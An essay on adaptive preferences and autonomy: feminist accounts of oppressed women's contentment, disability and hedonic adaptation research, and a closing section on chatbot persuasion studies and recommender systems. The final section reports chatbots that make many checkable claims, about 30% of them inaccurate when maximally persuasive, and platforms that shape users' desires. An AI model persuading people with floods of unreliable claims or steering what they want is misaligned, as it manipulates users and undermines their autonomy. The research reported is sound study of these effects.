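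Oshana's example is a woman living under the Taliban. She may not travel without a male relative or support herself, has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling, and must wear a burqa in public. She faces harsh punishment if she disobeys. Oshana argues that even if the woman endorses this life, it continues only because other people will it. By contrast, a newly released prisoner who meets Oshana's other requirements is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison.

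A Pirzadi woman seems to fall between these two. She has more freedom to act than the woman under the Taliban, but she has to deceive her husband to see a film, which suggests that he would otherwise decide whether she went. Oshana would probably say that her autonomy is limited, however sensible her bargain is.

Oshana's account explains what is wrong with the woman's situation without criticising her mind, but it does not identify which of her preferences to discount, because it assesses a whole life. A woman with no legal control over her children can still know that her tooth hurts, or have good reasons for preferring one daughter-in-law to another. The account does bear on consent. A husband who can overrule his wife on everything important cannot claim that his authority comes from her agreement.

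Christman objects that Oshana's account is implicitly committed to an egalitarian ideal, because on her account no other political arrangement would be compatible with autonomy. Meyers adds that some people thrive on resisting oppressive norms and seem highly autonomous while doing so. Others find it disrespectful to tell a competent woman who endorses her way of life that she is not autonomous. Some philosophers, including Natalie Stoljar, reply that judging someone non-autonomous implies no disrespect. This seems right about the judgement itself, since a person may lack power through no fault of her own, but it is less reassuring if officials then use the judgement to ignore what she says.

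Stoljar has also defended what she calls the feminist intuition, roughly that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. Her view concerns the norm a person accepts, not how much power the person has. She questions tests that rely on self-worth by using Benson's example of a student who thinks her worth depends on her looks. The student may spend so much on beauty treatments to raise her sense of her own worth. She can think clearly, defend her choices and try to respect herself while still applying a false and demeaning standard.

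Stoljar's test would distinguish between Pirzadi women who behave the same way but have different reasons for veiling. It would count against a woman who veils because she believes that decent women should keep out of sight, since her preference depends on a norm that restricts women, but not against one who wears the burqa to hide her old clothes, which requires no such belief. Many women will fall between the two, such as one who regards veiling as religious devotion and also thinks that women should be free to study and work. Someone has to decide whether her norm is oppressive, and she may understand it better than the person deciding. Critics of such strongly substantive views also object that they confuse governing oneself with governing oneself correctly.

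In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) tries to avoid that objection by setting a standard for the options a person has rather than the one she prefers. She calls her account indirectly substantive. On this view, no way of life is non-autonomous in itself, but a person's circumstances can leave her insufficiently autonomous.

To see how this differs from Stoljar's view, imagine two sisters who both believe that women should live in seclusion. One has a degree, a job offer and a family who would support her whatever she decided. The other would lose her home if she went out alone. Stoljar's approach would probably discount both preferences, because both sisters accept the same norm. Terlazzo's approach gives a reason to doubt only the second sister's preference, and that reason lies in her circumstances. This seems more respectful, and it identifies what an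 institution should change.

Terlazzo's test still requires a standard for which options people should have, since a choice between forty kinds of tea does not make up for the lack of a school. The test may also miss some adapted preferences. The first sister, like the monk whose gate has just opened, may have gained her options only last week. And someone could persuade people to approve of one way of life without closing off any other.

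One could combine the approaches and discount a preference most heavily when it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person also lacked decent alternatives. This would respect the preferences of a woman who fasts for religious reasons although she has plenty of food, and of a woman who has few options but lives well. It would still miss someone who has decent options but whose approval of her situation is flawed. Catriona Mackenzie reconciles the theories differently, suggesting that autonomy has several dimensions, including the opportunities people have to decide important matters and the skills they use in deciding. A Pirzadi woman might have plenty of skill but few opportunities, in which case Oshana and the defenders of procedural tests could both be describing her correctly.

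### Did they prefer something better all along?

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks that most of this debate rests on a mistake about what these women prefer. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose. Someone prefers X to Y if she would choose X after careful thought and with all the relevant information, even if she never longs for X or has never heard of it. On this definition, the fox in the sour grapes fable preferred grapes all along, because he would have jumped for them if he could have reached them, even though he had stopped craving them.

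Baber applies this to the women in Nussbaum's book. Jayamma would have taken a better job at the kiln if anyone had offered her one. She correctly believed that nobody would, and it made sense not to waste energy on anger. Vasanti ranked a home without beatings above a home with occasional beatings, and ranked both above living on the street. She stayed because she thought her choice was between the last two. Her mistake was about the facts, since her own family took her back. It is hard to believe that the women in Andhra Pradesh would have said they liked dirty water if asked. Baber thinks they learned what was possible and acted on a preference they already had.

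Baber contrasts these women with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister from the vault and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that in such a situation a person's values and morals somehow change. The hostages did not readily take the chance to escape, so Baber accepts that their preferences really had changed. She thinks such a change is rare, both among hostages and among poor women.

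If Baber is right, critics don't need Khader's perfectionism or Nussbaum's list. On her view, institutions should help these women because doing so would satisfy preferences the women already have. Baber can also explain why it is better to improve people's lives than to help them accept bad ones. She has trained herself not to crave bread and cheese, which spares her some frustration, but she would be even better off if she could eat them without gaining weight.

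Baber's explanation fits many of the cases, including much of what the Pirzadi women say. But it is hard to test, because Baber concludes that a woman who takes a better option preferred it all along, and allows that a woman who doesn't take it may reasonably doubt that the offer is genuine. If Khader's third condition is right, we should also expect people to take better options often, so the fact that Vasanti left her husband doesn't show whether Baber or Khader is right. We would have to know whether Vasanti needed only information about her family or also had to be talked out of thinking that wives should put up with violence.

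Surveys about domestic violence raise the same problem on a larger scale. Baber cites one in which 96% of women in Rwanda said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. She suggests that many women who answered such questions were reporting their local rules rather than their own values. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Studies found that secondary education and household wealth most consistently predicted whether women rejected it. Baber infers that women learned about other ways of living and began to distinguish what their rules allowed from what was right.

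That is possible, but the same figures would appear if education had changed the women's values. Even on Baber's reading, someone who has never distinguished the local rules from what is right may act on those rules and teach them to her children. She may be disposed to reject them if she learned more, but her present approval is still a poor guide to whether the rules are good. An observer should therefore discount that approval whether or not she secretly prefers something better. Baber also concedes that some women might prefer a code that subordinates them even with full information, and Baber can give no reason to discount their preference.

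*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber can explain some women who receive small loans and start to earn money, but still act as though they were subordinate to men. These women want both the income and the social recognition that obedient wives receive. Although this looks like a clever bargain, much like the trip to the cinema, the essay argues that people who keep up such a pretence as a way of life develop a divided consciousness, which makes it hard for them to tell a rational choice from a rationalisation and stops them from freeing themselves. If so, asking such a woman whether she is only pretending may not settle the matter, because she may no longer be sure.

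Microcredit also complicates the advice to give people more options. Khader points out that a woman who starts to earn may face more violence at home, and concludes that income empowers women only if it helps them flourish. Cudd replies that this makes the woman a hostage to her husband's reaction, and that institutions should both raise women's incomes and reduce domestic violence. Doing both seems the better policy, but a lender who can supply only the loan still has to decide whether to offer it.

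### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

Part of the disagreement between Khader and Baber may come from the word "preference", which people use for several states of mind. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing the word with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values".

A mother may keep her daughter home from school after the age of ten for different reasons. She may believe, wrongly, that no educated girl finds a husband. She may want her daughter to study but keep her at home because the road is dangerous. She may feel no desire for her daughter to study because nobody she knows has studied. Or she may believe on principle that girls belong at home. A survey would record the same preference in all four cases. But accurate information might change the false belief, a safe road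 would change the choice, and meeting girls who enjoy school might make her want her daughter to study. Baber's explanation accounts well for the first two cases but much less well for the last.

The article regards adaptive values as especially problematic because people's values are central to who they are and to what gives their lives meaning. Trying to change these values is likely to cause inner conflict and distress, and may leave people less able to act. Some values are also sacred, meaning that a community treats them as infinitely important, refuses to compare them with anything else, and considers even deliberating about them a violation.

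Khader's procedure depends on deliberation, so it faces a serious difficulty if the mother holds seclusion sacred. Even a polite question about what she would accept in exchange for it may offend her as much as an order would. An official who takes the article's advice will consider that harm before deciding whether to raise the subject. The harm is a good reason to hesitate before trying to change the mother's mind, but it does not make her approval evidence that seclusion is good for her daughter.

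## Contented people with disabilities: when discounting is the mistake

Some people say they are doing well in conditions that outsiders would dread, and they are right. An observer who discounts what they say sees a problem where there is none. This mistake may be most common in judgments about disabled people.

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outsiders think such people live undesirable lives. They concluded that quality of life depended on harmonious relationships and a balance between body, mind and spirit, whether people rated their lives highly or poorly. The sample was small, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how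 common contentment is, and nearly half of this group did not call their lives good.

Outsiders often expect life with a disability to be much worse than disabled people report. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill 1999) describes a study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia, which is paralysis of all four limbs after an injury high in the spine, rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of the emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own quality of life would be average or better if they became quadriplegic. Gill's summary comes from Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and has a reason to pick favourable studies. But researchers with no such reason have found similar gaps for other conditions, including kidney failure.

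### Do people adapt to disability?

One explanation is hedonic adaptation, in which people's happiness moves back towards its earlier level after their circumstances change. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein 1999) defines it as a weakening of the feelings that good or bad circumstances produce.

The most famous study is by the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues, who in 1978 compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 lottery winners and 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the lottery winners at 4.00. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that the gap between the accident victims and the comparison group was statistically significant. Many writers wrongly cite the study as showing that paralysed people are as happy as anyone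 else, though the accident victims were happier than most people would probably guess. The study compared different people at one time, so it could not show whether anyone's happiness had recovered.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared the everyday moods of 49 patients with kidney failure with those of healthy people. Most of the patients spent about three hours attached to a blood-filtering machine three times a week. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and a similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random moments and asked how they had felt just before, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

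The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With so few people, the true gap could still be as large as about 0.3. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted a far worse average mood of −0.38, about a full point below their estimate for their own typical week.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the study might have attracted happier patients. To check, Riis and colleagues asked many of those who had declined about their usual mood. Their average was 0.74, much the same as the participants'. The researchers could not ask patients who had died or given up treatment, some of whom may have adapted less well.

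To see recovery in life satisfaction directly, researchers need to follow the same people from before they become disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee did this with a British survey that asked people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They counted only people who were unable to work as disabled. Among 61 people with five consecutive years of answers, average satisfaction was about 4.8 before disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later.

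In a larger analysis, they estimated how much disability lowered satisfaction at first and after three years. Severe disability, which left people unable to do at least one everyday activity such as climbing stairs, initially lowered satisfaction by 0.60 points. For someone disabled throughout the previous three years, past disability lowered satisfaction by a further 0.055 points but reduced the effect of present disability by 0.249. This left a loss of about 0.41, so people had recovered about 30% of the initial loss. For moderate disability, the loss fell from about 0.41 to 0.20, a recovery of about half.

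The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed British and German surveys in 2007 and found little adaptation to disability. He followed 679 people in one survey for an average of seven years before they became disabled and seven years after, and 272 people in the other for a shorter time. Their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and mostly stayed down.

Oswald and Powdthavee used the same surveys, and they think statistical methods explain much of the disagreement. They found recovery when they compared each person only with himself or herself at other times. The recovery disappeared when they used a method that, like Lucas's, also relies on differences between people. Such a method could hide recovery if the people who stay disabled longest were less satisfied to begin with. But Lucas's longer record before disability gives a better idea of how satisfied people used to be, since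 many will have been getting ill for years before they stopped work.

Later studies have not settled how much people adapt. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) used the German survey and found that working-age men who became disabled eventually returned to the same level of satisfaction as men without disabilities. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their satisfaction fell sharply and then partly recovered, by amounts that varied considerably between groups. *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing* (Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones, 2024) combined 27 years of British data. People who become disabled are often already worse off, but after allowing for this, the study still found that both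 becoming and staying disabled had harmful effects.

Dickson and colleagues also show how easy it is to mistake physical recovery for adaptation. In 43% of cases where people reported a health condition that limited their work, they no longer reported one at their next interview. Continuing to count them as disabled would make any improvement in well-being from their recovery look like psychological adaptation.

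Personality and money also seem to affect how well people fare after becoming disabled. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) followed 307 people who became disabled and found that, after four years, fairly agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than fairly disagreeable ones. In *Health, wealth, and happiness*, a study of Americans near or past retirement, people with above-median wealth before they became disabled lost less well-being than those with less.

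On average, people seem to adapt partially, though some recover fully and others never do.

### Why a rating might be high

Suppose a woman on dialysis says her life is very good. She may feel well again. She may have lowered her standards, so she now calls a mediocre week very good. She may have come to care about different things. Or her answer may need no explanation, because outsiders were wrong to expect a worse one. More than one of these can be true, but only lowered standards would make her rating misleading about how she feels.

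Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients had lowered their standards, since a patient might call a moment "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". But they cite an earlier study in which the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings of a condition grew when the points on the scale were defined more clearly. If the gap existed because the two groups read the scale differently, clearer definitions should have shrunk it.

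Patients also don't seem to have lowered their standards for everything. The people on dialysis rated their health at 3.8 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), while the healthy people rated theirs at 2.2. The dialysis patients knew they were ill but were still in a fairly good mood. Similarly, Stockel found that people's satisfaction with life recovered more than their ratings of their health. These people are therefore unlike the Bengali widows as Sen described them, who seemed to regard illness as normal.

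Still, lowered standards may account for some of the recovery in surveys. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that surveys probably overstate adaptation for this reason. It compared the scores people gave with graphs of their satisfaction over ten years. Of the 1,127 people whose graphs showed a large enough change, only 147 appeared to have adapted, even on a very loose definition. But graphs of the past can also be inaccurate, because people misremember how they felt. In the dialysis study, healthy people remembered the past week as worse than they had reported at the time, while the patients remembered theirs accurately.

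Changed values are harder to detect, because a former runner who now cares more about music may also feel better and rate her life higher. Someone would have to ask her what mattered to her before and after she became disabled. But if her values have changed, her rating is still accurate. Like Pettigrew's Holt, who came to love being a parent, she may have discovered something worth caring about.

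People may also understand questions about their quality of life differently. *A Matter of Taste?* describes people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who answer such questions by reporting the good things they still experience. They treat their disabilities as facts of life and do not compare their lives with how they were before. If so, a high rating is an honest report that their lives contain good things, but an observer can learn little from it about what they have lost to the disease.

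There is strong evidence that outsiders predict badly. Riis and colleagues also asked the patients how they would feel living the life on dialysis described to the healthy people. The patients' answers averaged 0.63, almost the same as their estimate of their own typical week, so the description was probably fair. The healthy people may have predicted such low moods because they thought only about the machine and the diet and forgot that patients still watch television and see friends. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* favours this explanation, along with a failure to foresee adaptation, but Riis and colleagues mention evidence against the first explanation.

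### Barnes and the assumption that disability is bad

Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), argues that being physically disabled makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. She allows that some disabled people are worse off, and that particular disabilities have drawbacks. Her evidence includes testimony from many disabled people who say they value their disabilities or would not choose to lose them. A critic may answer that these people have adapted, so their testimony shows only how well they cope.

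Barnes thinks this answer begs the question. People with two working legs have adapted to walking, and nobody discounts their satisfaction with it. The critic must therefore think something is wrong with adapting to disability in particular. The obvious reason to think so is that disability is bad, but that is the claim in dispute.

She adds that the same reasoning would discount the contentment of other minorities. A gay man in a hostile town might say he is glad to be gay. A neighbour who thinks homosexuality is a misfortune could explain this by saying that the man could not change, was miserable wanting to be straight, and so learned to value what he had. Even if all of this were true, it would not show that the man is wrong about his life. It convinces the neighbour only because the neighbour already thinks being gay is bad.

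Barnes seems right that pointing to adaptation is not enough to discount the testimony of contented disabled people. But it doesn't follow that nothing could justify discounting it. A feudal lord could use the same argument to complain that his critics merely assume serfdom is bad. They can answer by pointing to the serf's hunger and to what the lord is allowed to do to the serf, neither of which depends on the serf's opinion. Barnes's critics need similar evidence about disability.

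Surveys show that satisfaction drops when people become disabled, and on most estimates it does not fully recover. Barnes can explain the drop by distinguishing becoming disabled from being disabled, just as moving to a foreign country can be miserable for a year even if the country is no worse a place to live. The distinction does not explain a gap that remains after three years, when people have had time to adjust. But some of that gap may come from losing work, money or company. Oswald and Powdthavee studied people who could not work, and although they adjusted for income, they could not adjust for inaccessible buildings or employers who ignore disabled applicants. Their figures therefore cannot show how much of the loss would remain in a fairer society.

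The figures on disabled people's contentment also combine very different conditions. Constant pain is bad in almost any society, and a person's report of pain is hardly evidence that her condition makes no difference. Deafness need not be painful. The evidence may therefore justify doubting reports of contentment from people with some disabilities but not others, and a general claim about disabled people is likely to be wrong about some of them.

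Another reason to trust what disabled people say is that, unlike a serf who would be content with anything, they give ratings that vary with their conditions. In the British data, people without disabilities averaged 5.28, those with moderate disabilities 4.69 and those with severe disabilities 4.05.

### Disbelieving people because of who they are

Some people think discounting disabled people's contentment also wrongs them. Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice makes him believe a speaker less than he should. Barnes applies this idea to disability. When a man who uses a wheelchair says he enjoys his life, people may praise his courage, as if he could not have meant it. He knows far more than they do about what his life is like, but they doubt him because they pity people like him.

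Wrongly discounting disabled people's contentment can have serious consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* notes that judgements about well-being affect how people allocate scarce resources, which may go to patients who seem to have better prospects. An emergency doctor who thinks that life with quadriplegia is miserable may describe it that way to a newly injured patient deciding about treatment.

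Doubting a disabled person's report of being content is not always unjust. A nurse who checks a patient's blood pressure after he says he feels fine is not prejudiced against him, because she would do the same with anyone. An observer could ask whether he would believe the same report from someone without a disability. If he would, he needs a reason other than the disability itself to doubt the disabled person.

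*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* offers such a reason. It reports that adults with Down syndrome rate their own lives higher than carers and others who answer on their behalf do, and suggests that the adults may have had too few experiences to compare their lives with anything else. That could be true of a man whose family has never let him travel or choose his friends, and letting him do so could test it. But the carers' experience is limited too, since none of them has lived with Down syndrome. Unless someone has checked, the carers' ratings could just as well be mistaken.

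Parents have also objected to relying on high ratings. *In the Literature* (2006), by a parent who is also a patient, discusses teenagers born at extremely low weight who gave their lives high scores. It quotes a social worker who thinks it is "a mistake to confuse coping mechanisms with quality of life". The writer wants facts about conditions and treatments, and a parent making a decision about a baby surely needs them. But someone who copes well may enjoy her dinner and her friends as much as anyone, and if she does, coping has improved her life. The social worker's point is stronger if the teenagers are distressed despite their high scores. Riis and colleagues looked for hidden distress in people on dialysis and did not find it.

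Another worry is that if we believe people who say they are contented, they will get less help. Oswald and Powdthavee suggest that courts should take adaptation into account, which would mean paying less to injured people who are likely to become happy again. Begon's distinction between well-being and justice helps here. If a driver paralyses a cyclist and she is happy again in three years, a court can believe that she is happy and still make him pay in full, because he owes her for what he took from her.

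### Giving up years of life for a cure

A stronger reply to Barnes is that many disabled and ill people would give up much of their remaining life for a cure. In a 1978 study, David Sackett and George Torrance asked people to trade length of life against health, as Jyani and colleagues later did in India. Dialysis patients valued their lives at 0.56 on average, where 1 is full health. Healthy people gave an even lower figure, 0.39, but patients who would give up more than four years in ten to be healthy do not seem to regard their illness as a mere difference.

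This reply is hard to dismiss because it relies on the patients' own word. Anyone who trusts them when they say they feel fine should also listen when they say they would give up years of life to be well. Economists distinguish experience utility, which is roughly how good someone's life feels as it happens, from decision utility, which is how strongly they favour that life when choosing. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, discuss the implications of this difference for public policy. The two seem to differ for people on dialysis, who feel nearly as good as healthy people do but would sacrifice a great deal to become healthy.

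Perhaps patients who would give up years of life for health are making the same mistake as outsiders. Riis and colleagues asked their patients how they would feel if they had never had kidney trouble. The patients predicted an average mood of 1.16, but the healthy people's moods averaged only 0.83. If patients overestimate how happy health would make them, they may offer too many years for it. But Riis and colleagues point out that people also value meaning, achievement and identity. A patient who would give up years to travel freely or finish her career is not necessarily wrong about how happy health would make her.

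A person's willingness to trade years of life to be rid of a condition also does not show whether she wants to escape the condition itself or the way others treat her. A gay man in the hostile town might give up years of his life to be straight, mostly because the town treats him so badly. Mistreatment is a weaker explanation for dialysis patients' willingness to trade, since they would still need dialysis in a kinder society. It could be a better explanation for people who are deaf or use wheelchairs.

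The trade-off evidence therefore counts against the claim that kidney failure leaves people no worse off, and perhaps against similar claims about other illnesses, but not against a patient who says only that her life is good. She can enjoy her life, mean what she says and still want it to be longer and easier, so the fact that she would take a cure does not refute her.

### Two tests applied to one contented woman

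Imagine Nadia, a mountain guide who damaged her spinal cord in a fall at twenty-six. She is now forty, uses a wheelchair, translates novels, and lives with her husband in a flat that suits them both. She says her health is worse than most people's but her life is very good. When her phone prompts her at random moments to record how she feels, her answers are as cheerful as her neighbours'. She has read about an operation that might let her walk, and does not want to risk it.

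A capabilities test would measure whether Nadia has the opportunities on Nussbaum's list, which include being healthy. If health requires feeling and movement in her legs, she lacks a central capability. A critic could say that after fourteen years her willingness to live without it is a habit, and Nussbaum's rule gives such habits no weight. The critic would then discount her contentment and conclude that she is badly off. That would be a mistake, because nothing else about her life suggests that she is. She can also compare her life with the one she had before, unlike someone who has known only one way of living.

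Nussbaum could fairly object that the critic is misusing her rule. She designed it for choosing a society's basic principles, where it gives sensible results. If the town hall has no ramp and Nadia says she is used to staying outside, the council should still build one, because she is entitled to take part in politics whether or not she minds being left out. The mistake is using the same rule to judge how well her life is going.

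Nussbaum might also say that Nadia can be healthy enough without walking, so she lacks nothing on the list. This seems right, but it requires deciding how much bodily function a good life needs. People who have lived without a particular function are an obvious source of evidence about that. If the critic discounts what they say because they lack that function, he excludes the evidence he needs to set the standard.

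Nadia passes Christman's test if she would not feel alienated from what she now values after reflecting on how she came to value it. She might well pass. Like the pianist with the strict parents, she can hate how it started and still love her work. In that case, the test correctly leads us to accept her contentment.

But suppose she grew up thinking, as many people do, that a life in a wheelchair is a tragedy. When she reflects that she took up translation only because she could no longer climb, she feels ashamed of being happy. She thinks a real mountaineer would still be grieving, and that her new tastes come from the accident and are not really her own. She still enjoys translating, but her love of it would fail Christman's test, even though the only thing wrong with her is an old prejudice about people like herself.

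Christman could say that the prejudice distorts her reflection, so her shame does not count. That is probably right, but an observer would first have to decide that her shame, rather than her contentment, is the distortion. The observer cannot decide this from her feelings of alienation, and her phone's record of how she feels while she works would be more help.

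## Chatbots and recommender systems: beliefs and preferences shaped by AI today

Researchers can study AI's influence on a small scale by randomly assigning some people to talk to a chatbot that tries to persuade them and others to talk to one that does not. They cannot study the effects of purdah this way, because they cannot randomly assign women to grow up in it. The chatbot experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions within minutes, but they provide much less evidence that AI can change what people value or make them approve of the way they live.

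### How far a conversation can move someone

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders. In three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

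Compared with the control group, randomly recruited members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. The chatbots moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

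Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI's speed and length made more difference. The chatbots normally wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the chatbots were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

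*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined what makes chatbots persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Giving the models information about the user so they could tailor their arguments, a common worry about AI, added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to present facts and evidence helped more, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than using no particular strategy.

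The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose what a chatbot said. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial one. So someone who wants to persuade a lot of people may not need the most powerful AI.

### Beliefs, attitudes, actions and values

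Suppose a chatbot talks to a woman about a tax on sugary drinks. She might come to believe that such taxes reduce tooth decay. She might support the tax or sign a petition for it. Or she might come to care more about public health, and less about people's freedom to eat what they like, in everything she thinks about from then on. Only the last is a change in her values, and it most resembles the changes in the cases of Beth and the deferential wife.

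There is good evidence that AI can change beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot made people less confident in conspiracy theories, and the effect had not faded two months later. A later study found that chatbots can also persuade people to adopt such theories.

Attitudes to policies change too, but most of the change fades. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, they surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Still, a change that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from people telling researchers what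 they want to hear. An effect of about two points is also fairly large for one short conversation. It is unclear whether the effects of many conversations would add up, which matters because people may talk to the same chatbot every day for years.

Chatbots can also affect what people do. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence. When people got another £1 to divide some months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect. The sums were also small, so the initial effect may not extend to larger donations.

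None of these experiments measured values, and they asked people about public policy and charity, not about how their own lives were going. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people come to want, but their most direct evidence is mostly about outcomes other than what people want. For example, they cite an experiment in which changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw affected the emotions they expressed, and another in which people who left Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These are real effects on large groups of people, but one can infer little from them about lasting values.

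### Reasons, or just a lot of claims?

Suppose a chatbot tells a man who opposes a congestion charge that traffic fell in three cities that introduced one. The claim is true and new to him, and he changes his mind. His new opinion should pass a procedural test, because he learned something relevant, nobody had to hide anything from him, and he would have no reason to feel estranged from the opinion if he looked back on how he formed it.

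Chatbots seem to become less accurate as they become more persuasive. In the 2025 study, a separate AI model rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. But for a version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told the model to use facts and evidence. They estimated that a chatbot designed to be as persuasive as possible would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

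The false claims do not seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model gets more claims wrong when it tries to produce as many as possible.

The 2026 study suggests that persuasiveness depends mainly on how many claims a persuader makes. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Across the groups of humans and chatbots, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that the persuader had lied or made things up.

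Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade people more, and a procedural test should treat them differently. Perhaps the man's real worry about the congestion charge was how his disabled mother would get to hospital, and the chatbot's nineteenth claim was that disabled drivers are exempt. A longer list was more likely to include the reason that mattered to him. Or he may have assumed that anyone with so much to say must have a strong case, in which case an equally long list of falsehoods would have impressed him just as much. He would probably explain his new opinion by citing traffic, not the length of the list, so the list's length might count as a covert influence in Colburn's sense.

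Even if he did respond to reasons, those reasons may have been false. Most procedural tests allow false beliefs as long as they are consistent. Christman's later test does better because it depends on how the man would react to an adequate account of how he formed his opinion. If he learned that the exemption did not exist, he might well reject the opinion.

If true and false claims persuade the man about equally well, his support for the charge is good evidence in its favor only if the chatbot was reliable. An observer who wants to know whether the charge is a good idea would learn more by checking the chatbot's claims than by asking the man how sure he is.

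This is not a reason to distrust opinions merely because they came from an AI. Among the human persuaders, too, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and some of the chatbots were more accurate than the humans. Anyone who discounts an opinion that came from 37 unchecked claims by a chatbot should also discount one that came from the same claims by a canvasser.

### What users want to want

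A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or songs someone sees or hears next, usually without arguing for anything. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, judges these systems partly by Frankfurt's test, asking whether they help people act on the desires they want to act on. He thinks most current systems fail this test.

Brown gives a simplified formula for how a social media platform ranks posts. A post's score is 1 times the probability that the user will like it, plus 3 times the probability that she will comment, 10 times the probability that she will share it, and 4 times the predicted time she will spend on it. Posts that are likely to be clickbait or low-quality news lose points. The formula doesn't measure whether she is glad to be someone who watches such things. If she stops on a video for twelve seconds, she may love it, hate it or be distracted by a conversation. She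 may also wish she could look away but be unable to, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

Some evidence suggests that many people are in this position. Brown describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Nobody paid them to, but 78% set limits and kept them until the final weeks of the experiment. On average, people used their phones for 22 minutes less a day. The limits are better evidence of what people wanted than their scrolling, because they chose the limits in advance.

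But Frankfurt's test has the same weakness here as with the deferential wife. If a platform makes someone proud of being online all day, her scrolling will match her second-order desires. Brown partly avoids this problem because he thinks being authentic also requires understanding oneself.

Recommendations can help people learn about themselves, but they can also mislead them. Brown mentions Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women. In one of his invented cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. But the system may have shown her those posts only because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

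Farah fully endorses her wish to see less of her family, so it passes Frankfurt's test. But the wish is still a poor guide to what is good for her, because it depends on a false belief about herself. Brown would have platforms explain what they mean by "users like you" in their recommendations. Farah might call her mother if she knew that the phrase meant people who live nearby.
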